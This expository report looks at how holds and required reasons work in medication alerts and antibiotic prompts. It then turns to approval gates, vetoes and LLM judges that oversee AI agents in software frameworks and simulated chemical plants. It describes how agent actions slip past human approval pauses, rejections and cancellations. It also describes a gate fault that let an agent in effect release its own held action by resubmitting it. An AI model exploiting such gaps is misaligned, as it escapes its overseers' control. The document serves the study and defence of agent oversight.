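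Showing people the reason for a hold is not enough to make them accept it. Clinicians override medication alerts that name the interaction on the screen. The Tupolev crew had the other aircraft on their display, at their own altitude, and still followed the controller. Pilots who can see the traffic may be more inclined to override, because they trust their own view of it. A visible reason probably helps most where the person would otherwise assume the hold was a fault, as the signaller at Redcar did.

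Ground avoidance largely prevents these problems by leaving the person nothing to decide, but that depends on its activations almost always being correct. The batch reactor's high-pressure trip works similarly, but the safety agent acts on less certain dangers, so more of its holds will be false and the supervisor has to judge them.

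## Trials of hard stops and required reasons

Some channels require whoever releases a held action to record a reason first. At the batch reactor, a box could open on the shift supervisor's screen whenever the safety agent held a feed increase, and the increase would go through once the supervisor typed something into it.

Requiring a written reason could make releases safer in four ways. It slows the supervisor down, and writing about a pump may make them realise that nobody has looked at it. It makes the supervisor answerable, because a colleague could read the reason and ask about it. It tells the next shift what still needs repair, as in "pump running, status sensor failed, checked on site". It can also help engineers identify false holds, for example if supervisors blame the same sensor twenty times in one month.

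Each effect depends on something different. The delay works even if nobody reads the reason. Answerability requires that someone will read it and that the supervisor knows this before deciding. The next shift and the engineers need reasons that are specific and true, which a required text field can't guarantee.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because hospital software can show different alerts to different groups of clinicians.

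### A required reason and a near-hard stop

In August 2006 the epidemiologist Brian Strom and his colleagues began two randomised trials at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Each tested a stronger alert to deter clinicians from ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, together with a second drug.

In one trial the second drug was an ibuprofen-type anti-inflammatory painkiller. Half the clinicians saw the usual passive message box, and the others saw a customised alert that required a response. According to the trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah (2009), the response was a "reason for override", and the hypothesis was that pausing to enter it would make clinicians less likely to prescribe the two drugs together.

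The customised alert did not perform as predicted. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports that clinicians dropped the order after 25 per cent of the customised alerts and 28 per cent of the passive ones. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert (95 per cent confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). These results are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but not with the large improvement the researchers had hoped for.

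In the other trial, the second drug was trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Strom called this combination one of the very few drug interactions known to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The trial tested a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The comparison group kept the existing pharmacist intervention.

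| | Painkiller trial | Antibiotic trial |
|---|---|---|
| What going ahead took | Entering a reason | Certifying the need by an inconvenient method |
| Comparison group | Passive message box | Pharmacist's intervention |
| Orders given up, new alert | 114 of 464 (25 per cent) | 111 of 194 (57 per cent) |
| Orders given up, comparison group | 154 of 560 (28 per cent) | 20 of 148 (14 per cent) |
| Length | 16 months | 6 months, stopped early |

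The university's review board ended the antibiotic trial because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had received a drug late, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. None of the four patients was harmed. The same board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that leaving half the clinicians without it would be unethical.

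The delays also show a weakness in the measure of success. The researchers counted an order as given up if the clinician did not repeat it within ten minutes, so abandoning a drug that the patient urgently needed would count as a success.

Clinicians in the near-hard-stop group gave up 111 of their 194 orders. At the comparison group's rate, they would have given up about 26, so the alert stopped roughly 85 more orders, and it caused four known delays. It therefore prevented more harm than it caused if the average delay did less than about 21 times the harm that an average order among those 85 would have done. The trial data can't show whether this was so, because some of the 85 patients may have needed both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at these hospitals received the combination, sometimes for good reasons, as with some HIV patients.

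Several differences could explain why one alert worked and the other did not. Typing a reason takes seconds, whereas the certification was meant to be inconvenient. The antibiotic interaction was also better established, so clinicians may have found its alert more convincing. The comparison groups differed too. Because the trials differed in all these ways at once, the effects can't be separated. But the painkiller trial suggests that a brief pause is not enough. The antibiotic trial shows that a large obstacle changes what people do, but it doesn't show that their judgment improves, because the alert also delayed treatment that patients needed.

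Most drug alerts do less harm than this. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Besides the near-hard stop, it describes one other troubling case: surgical wound infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. In both cases the software made it harder to give a drug that some patients needed.

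### A justification that colleagues can read

The strongest evidence for required reasons comes from a trial on antibiotic prescribing for colds, acute bronchitis and influenza. Viruses cause most of these illnesses, and many physicians prescribe antibiotics for them even though antibiotics don't work against viruses. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) describe the trial's design in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. They suspected that physicians already knew the guidelines, so more education would achieve little.

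When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, a prompt appeared with a summary of the guideline. The clinician could cancel the order without explanation, but to go ahead had to tick a box and type a justification, with no preset reasons to choose from. The prompt included a warning that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician left the justification blank, the software wrote "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" in the record.

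Persell and colleagues expected this to work in more than one way. The prompt would make clear that the guideline advised against the drug, and the prescriber's colleagues could judge the justification. Not prescribing would also become the default, which takes no extra effort and which people regret less if things go badly. The software suppressed the prompt for patients whose other conditions made the guideline less likely to apply, which prevented some false holds.

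The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomised whole practices, so that colleagues in the same building would not influence one another across groups. They tested two other measures at the same time: an on-screen list of alternative treatments, and a regular email comparing each clinician with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics, under a subject line such as "You are not a top performer". Each practice received none, one, two or all three of the measures for 18 months.

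Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, report the share of visits that ended with an inappropriate antibiotic:

| Measure | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1 per cent | 13.1 per cent | |
| Written justification | 23.2 per cent | 5.2 per cent | 7.0 points |
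| Suggested alternatives | 22.1 per cent | 6.1 per cent | 5.0 points, not statistically significant |
| Peer comparison | 19.9 per cent | 3.7 per cent | 5.2 points |

The confidence interval for the effect of the written justification ran from 2.9 to 9.1 points, so the effect was probably real but could have been less than half the estimate. The control group's rate fell by 11 points without any of the three measures, perhaps because everyone had received some education and knew that researchers were watching. A clinic that introduced the prompt without a comparison group would have credited it with the whole 18-point fall.

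The effect did not last after the prompt was removed. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the clinicians for another year. In their new analysis, the justification group's inappropriate prescribing rate was 6.1 per cent at the end of the trial, slightly higher than in the earlier analysis. A year later it was 10.2 per cent, while the control group's had fallen from 14.2 to 11.8 per cent, and the two no longer differed significantly. The peer-comparison group's rate rose only from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent and was still better than the control group's. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, the researchers thought that clinicians might have quickly noticed the missing prompts, whereas the peer-comparison emails might have changed how they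 saw themselves as professionals.

The effect may be weaker elsewhere, since the clinicians had volunteered and the trial paid about $1,200 for each full-time participant. In a small pilot of the same measures, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the three clinicians who had only the justification prompt reduced their rate by 8 points, and the four with no intervention reduced theirs by almost 9. These groups are far too small for the result to contradict the main trial. Clinicians could also have bypassed the veto by recording a different diagnosis, since the diagnosis triggered the prompt. The protocol included plans to measure antibiotic prescribing for other respiratory diagnoses to check for wider effects.

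The painkiller alert and the antibiotic prompt both required a reason, with very different results. The antibiotic prompt had a named audience for the reason and a visible penalty for leaving the box empty. The painkiller trial's registration describes the reason as a way to make prescribers pause and mentions no reader. That difference is the most useful one for a designer, but the patients' needs also differed. A patient with a cold can go home without an antibiotic, whereas a hospital patient in pain needs some other relief. Neither trial compared the same prompt with and without a reader.

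Later research is consistent with this but not conclusive. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, found that measures involving accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing for children more consistently than digital tools used alone. Because the review groups accountability with feedback, it doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a written reason.

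### Does being answerable make people check?

The prompt could have worked only because clinicians wanted to avoid the awkwardness of explaining themselves. For a channel that also has to release safe actions, it matters more whether people examine the evidence more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision. Psychologists have tested this with people who rely on automated aids.

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue in place of one's own checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map during simulated flights. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with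 0.2 for students without it. The aid also made six recommendations that the gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then varied what participants were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. What supervisors are accountable for therefore deserves some thought, because one who has to explain every late batch but never a release is accountable for output and not for the accuracy of release decisions.

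Among professional pilots, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that being told they were accountable had no significant effect on performance in a simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This result came from a post hoc analysis, and it could mean only that careful pilots also feel responsible. The pilots may already have felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them, which would be a reason to expect smaller effects on experienced shift supervisors than on students.

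Two smaller experiments are mildly encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students whom the experimenters had made accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources together with an AI agent. Expecting to justify their strategy made people share more with the agent, though this doesn't show that their judgement improved.

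Accountability can also make decisions worse. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites research in which people who anticipated a reviewer's preferences made poorer choices. If the plant manager reads the reasons and cares mostly about output, a supervisor may learn which phrases the manager likes.

These experiments mostly concern people who trust a machine too much, whereas the signaller at Redcar and the driver at Purley trusted a correct hold too little. Being answerable could help with both problems if it leads people to check the facts. But if only a release requires a reason, the easiest way for a supervisor to avoid questions is to uphold every hold without checking anything. In the antibiotic trial, upholding every hold was the desired result. At the reactor, it would leave more safe changes blocked, and the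 log would contain no sign of a bad decision.

### What people write in the box

A stated reason can help the next reader only if it contains useful information. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) covers about 292,000 overrides at six US veterans' medical centres. After an override, the order went to a pharmacist, who had to approve it before anyone dispensed the drug. The software required the prescriber to type a reason for the pharmacist if the interaction was classed as critical.

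Prescribers left the reason box blank for 53 per cent of the critical alerts they overrode. The software probably accepted a press of the space bar or the Enter key as an answer. Pharmacists on the research team rated a reason as useful if it clearly showed that the prescriber was aware of the interaction and if it described steps to limit the harm. They rated 43 per cent of the reasons entered as useful, so 20 per cent of all overrides of critical alerts had a useful reason.

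Many of the rest were too vague. A common entry was that the patient was already taking the combination. That may mean the patient had taken both drugs for years without trouble, or only that an earlier prescriber had made the same mistake. A pharmacist would have to phone to find out. The software also asked for only one comment per ordering session and copied it to every alert in that session, so a reason could be attached to an alert the prescriber had not been writing about.

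An override may be appropriate even if the reason box is blank. The audit cites earlier research in which a panel of experts reviewed patients' records and judged about 96 per cent of overrides appropriate. But when a prescriber has a good reason and doesn't record it, the pharmacist has to work it out again or let the order through.

A completed box can still contain a false reason. The auditors had no access to patients' records, so "will check blood tests weekly" would have counted as useful whether or not anyone took a blood sample. At Redcar, an honest signaller would have written "signal faulty". That reason is specific and relevant but wrong, and only someone who compared it with the position of the gates could have found the error. Blank and generic entries are easy to count, but to estimate how many reasons are false, plant staff have to check a sample of them against the equipment.

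#### Menus or free text

Menus of override reasons avoid the problem of a blank text box but create others. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) compares the menus at ten sites, which ranged from 3 reasons to 100. Many of the 177 different reasons across the sites had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three kinds of reason accounted for 78 per cent of overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

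Two of the override reasons match the two tests for release in safety rules. "Not clinically significant" means the clinician has found no danger, and "benefit outweighs risk" means the clinician accepts one. A clinician who chooses "will monitor" promises to do something about the danger later. According to the study, this takes a further step after the override, unless the alert lets the clinician order the test or change the dose on the spot. At the reactor, choosing "will watch the temperature" could start a reminder every ten minutes and put the task on the handover sheet.

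In a simulation, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015, *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*) had 20 prescribers use both an existing free-text design and a new one with a menu of reasons. The prescribers found the new design more efficient and gave more reasons that met the researchers' criteria for clinical appropriateness. However, the new design also changed when the box appeared and how prescribers reached it, so the menu may not explain all of the improvement. Five prescribers had trouble finding the new mechanism at first, and three thought the layout meant they could not override the alert at all, which would have made a soft stop work as a hard one.

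A menu also makes it easy for people to select a suitable reason when they don't actually have one. Every option on a well-designed list sounds appropriate, so an increase in appropriate reasons may be partly due to the list. Free text is harder to count and easier to leave vague, but it lets a careful person record evidence that no designer anticipated.

Menus help engineers look for false holds because software can count the answers. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examines this use of one menu option in intensive care. The answers are still the releaser's opinion, though. A cluster of "sensor fault" entries should prompt someone to inspect the sensor, but the entries alone don't justify switching off the check, because a real fault that people repeatedly misread would produce the same cluster. The veterans' audit suggests a safer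 use, which is to stop repeating an alert for a particular patient once a prescriber has explained it properly.

### A reason box for the control room

None of the results above comes from a control room. The findings on blank boxes probably apply there too, since tired people skip forms in any industry, but the size of the antibiotic effect probably doesn't carry over. In the year after that trial, the clinicians saw about 30 relevant patients each, most of whom did not get an antibiotic, so each clinician would have had to write only a few justifications a year. A supervisor who met several holds a night could write more than that in a week, and would soon paste in the same sentence each time.

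The physicians were also releasing their own orders. At the reactor, the supervisor releases a change that the software has proposed, which already provides some of the separation that the prompt's mention of colleagues was meant to create. But medicine had written guidelines on which antibiotics were inappropriate, and a plant would first have to agree on what counts as a bad release.

With those reservations, the evidence supports telling the supervisor before the release who will read the reason. The reader should be someone who understands the reactor and has no stake in the batch, such as an engineer from another unit. That person should read the reason before the feed goes up if there is time, but a review the next morning still makes the supervisor answerable. The software should accept a blank box only if the log then records that the supervisor gave no reason, as the antibiotic prompt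 did.

A sensible form would combine a short menu with one line of text. The supervisor would use the menu to mark the danger as absent, accepted or controlled by some other means, and the line to explain how they know. "Second pump running" records only a belief, so a better entry would be "discharge pressure 3.2 bar at the pump, read at 02:20", which the next shift can verify. Plants have an advantage over clinics because software can check many such entries against recorded measurements within seconds, as long as those measurements don't come from the sensor in dispute.

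Hard stops suit actions that can wait. A plant can refuse a feed increase for an hour, much as a doctor can send a patient with a cold home without antibiotics. Blocking a command to open the cooling valve is more like withholding warfarin from someone who needs it, so there the plant should use a soft stop or have a second person available at once. After the near-hard-stop trial, the Pennsylvania hospitals used a pharmacist's call for this purpose. Prescribers in the pharmacist group gave up only 14 per cent of orders within ten minutes, but a pharmacist on the phone can let a necessary order through, and the figures would not reflect calls made after ten minutes.

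Plants could test these choices in training simulators, since accidents are too rare to serve as the outcome. Crews would face a mixture of failed pumps and failed sensors, and half the crews would have to write a reason for releasing a stop, knowing that a named engineer would read it. The trainers would know the right decision in each case, so they could count the false releases, the safe changes left blocked, and the supervisors who sent someone to look at the pump.

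## Tests of software that holds an AI agent's actions

Asking a supervisor for a reason helps only if the feed stays at 400 kilograms an hour until the supervisor answers. A spring closes the reactor's feed valve during a trip, but a hold on a software agent is itself software and often runs inside the same program as the agent.

Programmers usually build such agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that passes a language model's requests to the tools that carry them out. Frameworks also offer functions for pausing until a person approves an action, cancelling a run and setting a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these functions in six open-source frameworks against four conditions:

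- Between a pause for approval and the decision, no consequential action takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- Once the user has seen that a run was cancelled or timed out, nothing more from it takes effect.

An action takes effect when the software can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. None of the six frameworks met every condition that applied to it. No framework formally guarantees these conditions. Khan inferred them from function names and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes pausing the whole workflow, not just one branch.

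### Actions that run during the pause

Suppose a language-model agent at the batch reactor issues two commands at once. One raises the feed, which needs the supervisor's approval, and the other opens a valve to send the previous batch to a storage tank. The framework pauses the first command but opens the valve. The supervisor notices that the tank is nearly full and rejects the plan, but liquid is already flowing into the tank.

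Khan found this fault in all five frameworks that request approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, requests human feedback only after the tool has run. These first tests used no language model. Small fixed programs wrote a line to a log wherever a real tool would have acted, so the log showed when each action took effect and how often.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Completed action repeats after the pause | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after the time limit |
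|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, before it reports the timeout |

The repeats happen because both versions of LangGraph restart a step from the beginning after someone approves it. If a step at the reactor added 20 kilograms of catalyst and then paused for approval to raise the feed, it would add another 20 kilograms once approved. Three of the other frameworks record completed work and continue from where it ended.

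Cancellation can depend on how a tool runs, which the operator never sees. In the Python frameworks, it failed for tools that ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that keeps running on its own. Khan also tested tools written in a style that Python can interrupt in three of the frameworks, and cancellation worked in all three. The OpenAI framework rejects a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt, so a programmer learns of the problem before the agent runs.

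A faster supervisor would not stop the parallel action, because the action finishes before the framework passes control to anything that could deliver a decision. Khan tried pauses from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, and the action took effect in all 20 runs at each length. In one demonstration, a real web request reached the server about half a second before the scripted rejection.

In LangGraph, whether an action waits for approval depends on its position relative to the pause. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval pause. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause ran before the decision. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the pause on its own branch. A programmer can therefore keep actions from running before the decision by placing the pause directly in front of every action that should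 wait for it.

### How often models issue parallel actions

The leak can occur only when a language model issues several commands at once. Khan gave models ten invented tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless look-up tools, and ran each task about 100 times per model. GPT-4o called the consequential tool together with a look-up in 14 per cent of runs, Llama 3.3 in 8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, while DeepSeek's model never did. Rates varied widely between tasks. On one clean-up job, the rate was 75 per cent for GPT-4o and 90 per cent for Llama.

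Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks most likely to cause a leak, 300 runs per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18 per cent, an action took effect while the run was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama for 56, Claude for 26 and DeepSeek for none. Whenever a model issued the parallel calls, the action went ahead. With GPT-4o, the same thing happened in 121 of 300 runs in LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 in LangGraph.js.

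These percentages do not show how often approvals fail in ordinary use, because Khan selected the tasks and built a workflow with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. The models had issued the consequential call alongside harmless look-ups. The random workflows suggest that if a programmer had put the pause in front of the consequential call, it would have held that call and let only the look-ups through. The 1,200 runs establish that a real model can trigger the fault, and that the framework does nothing to prevent it when the workflow is built this way.

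It is more worrying when a model issues two consequential actions together, since only one of them may require approval. Khan looked for this in customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, τ-bench, which should be closer to ordinary work. GPT-4o issued two or more consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 batches that contained at least one, and Claude never did. But when the job plainly had two independent parts, such as installing an update and telling the team, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are common in the benchmark, where 60 of 165 tasks need at least two consequential actions.

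Khan collected 13 public user complaints about related faults from three projects. Six concerned repeated actions, two concerned cancellation and five concerned parallel pauses. None of the reports about parallel pauses described an action that took effect while somebody was deciding. Khan suggests that users may not notice such actions, but they may also be rare.

### A gate outside the framework

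Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool must consult before it acts. The tool sends the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
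4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework can still start parallel branches or lose track of a cancelled thread, but the tool acts only after it receives a release. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. The gate also stopped the other faults Khan had found in the six frameworks.

This veto follows fixed rules and does not assess danger. The programmer decides which actions need approval, and a person decides what to do with each held action. The gate enforces that person's decision, so if a supervisor approves a bad feed increase, the increase goes ahead.

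Khan checked for false holds by running 20 customer-service episodes with the gate and approving every consequential action automatically. The gate released all 20 actions that the agent submitted and added about a thousandth of a second to each, but the test was small and the case was easy. Some false holds would come from badly chosen keys. If the reactor's agent used the key "raise feed" for every increase, the gate would release the first and refuse the rest as duplicates. If the agent instead used a new key for every attempt, the gate would not detect repeats, although it would still hold increases that needed approval.

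Even this small program had serious faults at first. Random testing showed that an agent could in effect release its own held action by submitting it again, marked as needing no approval. A later approval would then release the action a second time. A formal check of the gate's logic showed that rejecting an action after its release left contradictory records. Khan corrected both faults and proved the four properties for a model of the gate. The real code matched the model over 12 million random operations, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the properties also hold for the code.

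The guarantee depends on every consequential action passing through the gate. If a programmer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool acts immediately and the gate's log does not show it. Coalition analysis of the reactor revealed the same weakness in the operator's direct access to the feed controller. On a computer, the operating system can block other routes, which is a stronger remedy than listing them carefully. Khan configured Linux so that tools could make network connections only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time anyone uses it, so somebody is likely to fix it. Files and shared memory need further restrictions, which Khan also demonstrated.

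If the gate stops working, every tool that depends on it must wait. That is sensible for a payment or an email, but at the reactor, commands that make the plant safer would need a separate route or a backup gate. A plant can limit how long an action is held by adding a timer that rejects the action when the limit expires.

Khan designed both the tests and the remedy. The tests apply to particular releases, such as LangGraph 1.2.7, and the developers may since have corrected some of the faults. The tests also involved no physical equipment, and holding a physical action can cause problems that delaying an email does not.

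### Holding an agent that runs a plant

*OperAItor* tests vetoes on a simulated plant. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, a distillation column separates the liquids, and eleven automatic trips protect the equipment. When something breaks, a language-model agent can change the normal controllers' targets, start a standby pump or request a few other operations.

The agent's request passes through several layers before anything moves. If u₁ is the command from normal control, the later commands are:

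u₂ = S(u₁, a), u₃ = P(u₂, q), u₄ = F(u₃, f)

S combines normal control's command with the agent's request a. P then applies the protective system's orders, which depend on q, the trips now active. F represents the equipment, whose faults f determine what actually happens. For example, the agent may ask for a higher pressure target, which would normally close the hydrogen vent a little. If the pressure reaches 4.00 bar, a trip orders the vent fully open whatever the agent has asked for. The agent cannot overrule the trip because P is applied after S. But if the vent valve is damaged, it may still open only a fifth of the way.

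The trips also latch, meaning they stay active until they are reset. The one at 4.00 bar can be reset only after the pressure has fallen below 3.80 bar. The agent may request a reset for trips that leave the plant running, but not for the six that shut it down. The interface accepts the request only once the reading is back within the limit, so the agent cannot override a trip. Unlike real trips, the simulated ones read the true state of the plant, so a faulty sensor cannot affect them.

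The experiment put a veto between the agent's proposal and the first of these layers. It compared five arrangements, all of which first rejected commands that the interface could not carry out:

- No further check.
- A second call to the same language model, which judges the proposal.
- A simulation of the next 30 minutes, using an exact copy of the plant.
- A set of fixed rules called ADMIT, which check the agent's evidence, authority and procedures.
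- The same rules followed by a 30-minute simulation.

ADMIT requires something close to a stated reason. The agent has to name the hazard, cite the readings it relies on and list the procedural steps it has checked. Software then compares the citations with a trusted record of measurements, and the agent's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. Unlike a supervisor's reason for a release, this record comes from the agent that proposes the action.

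The researchers created 20 fault scenarios, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling, some with several faults at once. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The researchers tested four language models, one of them under two decision schedules, in 500 runs altogether. The table shows in how many of the 20 scenarios the plant stopped.

| Agent's model | No further check | Language-model judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
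|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Total out of 100 | 43 | 46 | 38 | 32 | 36 |

The totals favour fixed rules and suggest that the judge was slightly worse than no check at all. But nearly all of the difference comes from the first and last models in the table. For the three models between them, every arrangement led to 20 or 21 stops in 60 runs. One reason is that almost every combination failed in seven of the scenarios, which involved lost cooling or a leaking drum, so a veto had little chance to help there. *OperAItor* also ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance.

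A veto cannot fully explain the improvement for Llama, the smallest model, because a veto can only remove actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked agent did nothing, but with the fixed rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Filling in the required record, or reading the explanation of a rejection, may have led the model to a useful command. The arrangements also differed in how the agent planned its actions, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

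### What the judge and the rules missed

The language-model judge worked from written criteria, including whether a proposal would bring the plant closer to a trip, but it could not calculate a proposal's effect. In one scenario, the hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. The agent kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure target, and the judge let through so many of these changes that the reflux drum, a vessel at the top of the distillation column, ran low. The plant stopped about four hours into the run, after the original fault had gone. With the simulation check, the plant kept running.

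Sharing a model may have made the judge less useful, since Li and Hai found that repeated votes by one model were nearly identical. Under the repeated-decision schedule, the judge passed some proposals that preceded a stop and rejected others that could have helped. *OperAItor* does not give rates for either error, so the plant stops are the only measure of the judge's performance.

The researchers tested the fixed rules separately on 20 proposals that the rules should have refused. The rules blocked 12 and let eight through. Of the 12 blocked, four were attempts to bypass a protective function, six were requests for an emergency operation without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure. The rules also accepted all 20 records from a program that chose the best permitted action, so there were no false holds. In at least four of those records, however, the program asked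 only for the problem to go to someone else, because no single permitted action could have kept the plant within its limits. The researchers warn against treating the test as an estimate of safety, and a different set of bad proposals could have produced a very different figure.

A false hold does more harm in these scenarios than when the agent is only trying to raise production, because an untreated fault usually stops the plant. An agent has four attempts to get a proposal accepted. If all four fail, most of the arrangements send no new command. The simulation check can instead choose the least bad proposal if its forecast outcome is better than that of doing nothing. This option mattered because only 3 per cent of decisions under the repeated-decision schedule passed the check on the first attempt. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, running out of attempts triggers the handover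 to the fallback program or a human operator.

An unchecked action can also be worse than no action. In the scenario with a leaking drum, the unchecked agent lowered the target for the liquid level, so the controller drew off more liquid from the emptying drum. The plant stopped after 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. The simulation check led to a lower feed and a higher temperature target at the top of the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

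These results also depend on the simulated plant being paused while the software decided. With Mistral, a decision checked by simulation took 405 seconds on average. A failure of the reflux pump stops the plant in just under seven minutes, and in a separate test the monitoring software took up to two of those minutes to confirm the fault. On the same computer, the average decision would therefore have arrived after the plant had stopped. GPT-5 nano took 28 seconds with the fixed rules and 118 with the simulation. The simulation check also benefited from using an exact copy of the plant, whereas a model of a real plant would contain errors.

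### Drawings and selectors

Engineers can also build a veto from documents a plant already has. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) uses piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments connect. The language model may only observe the plant and make suggestions. Fixed-rule programs trace each suggestion through the drawing. They check whether the device exists, whether software can operate it, whether the suggestion agrees with the position the device takes when it fails, and what lies downstream. A list of forbidden actions for each scenario covers dangers the drawing does not show.

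Schall tested these checks in five synthetic scenarios, three of them based on a standard simulated chemical plant. In 43 deliberately constructed proposals, the checks caught every fault they were meant to cover. In a further 50 runs, language models made unsafe suggestions in 10 to 70 per cent of runs, and the checks again caught every one in the covered categories.

The high rate of unsafe suggestions is a good reason to have some check. The perfect score is weaker evidence, because a rule that forbids listed actions will catch them. A danger that nobody listed could still pass. At the batch reactor, the drawing would show that the feed valve exists and leads to the vessel, but not that a cooling pump is down tonight. The headline results also cover missed dangers, not false holds.

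In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) use selectors, long established in process control, instead of a separate veto. A selector receives several requests for the same valve or motor and passes on the lowest or the highest. Suppose a reactor's production agent requests a feed of 500 kilograms an hour and its pressure agent requests 420. A low selector sends 420 to the valve. When the pressure agent raises its request, the feed increases without anyone having to release a hold.

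In Nogueira and Skogestad's design, each control loop has its own language-model agent, and an orchestrator contains the selectors. They claim that the orchestrator resolves every conflict between limits by fixed rules, whatever the agents produce. The rules determine which request is passed on, but that request can still be wrong. If the pressure agent misreads its gauge and asks for 600, the selector will pass the production agent's 500. The researchers also tested a version in which another language model was the orchestrator, and the guarantee could extend to that version only if fixed rules still determined the final output.

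The design was tested on the ventilation of a dairy barn, in a four-day scenario that mixed different seasons. Rosenthal notes that this is its only demonstration. The agents ran on a single consumer graphics card, and each made a decision every five minutes, or about 1,150 over the four days. Each decision came with a written explanation for the operators' logbook. The main result is this auditable record, which does not by itself give a rate of false holds or missed dangers.

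## Automated agents that hold or release in service

The acetone plant simulation paused while its software reached a decision. Companies already run automated holds and releases on streets and working computers, where events continue during the decision. In San Francisco, software stops a driverless taxi, and a remote worker may have to release it. On programmers' computers, software now does much of the releasing too, and a person sees only the few actions it blocks.

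### Cars that wait for an answer

Waymo runs driverless taxis. When a power cut darkens a traffic light, the car's software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Occasionally it sends a request for confirmation before the car crosses. A "fleet response" team answers these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

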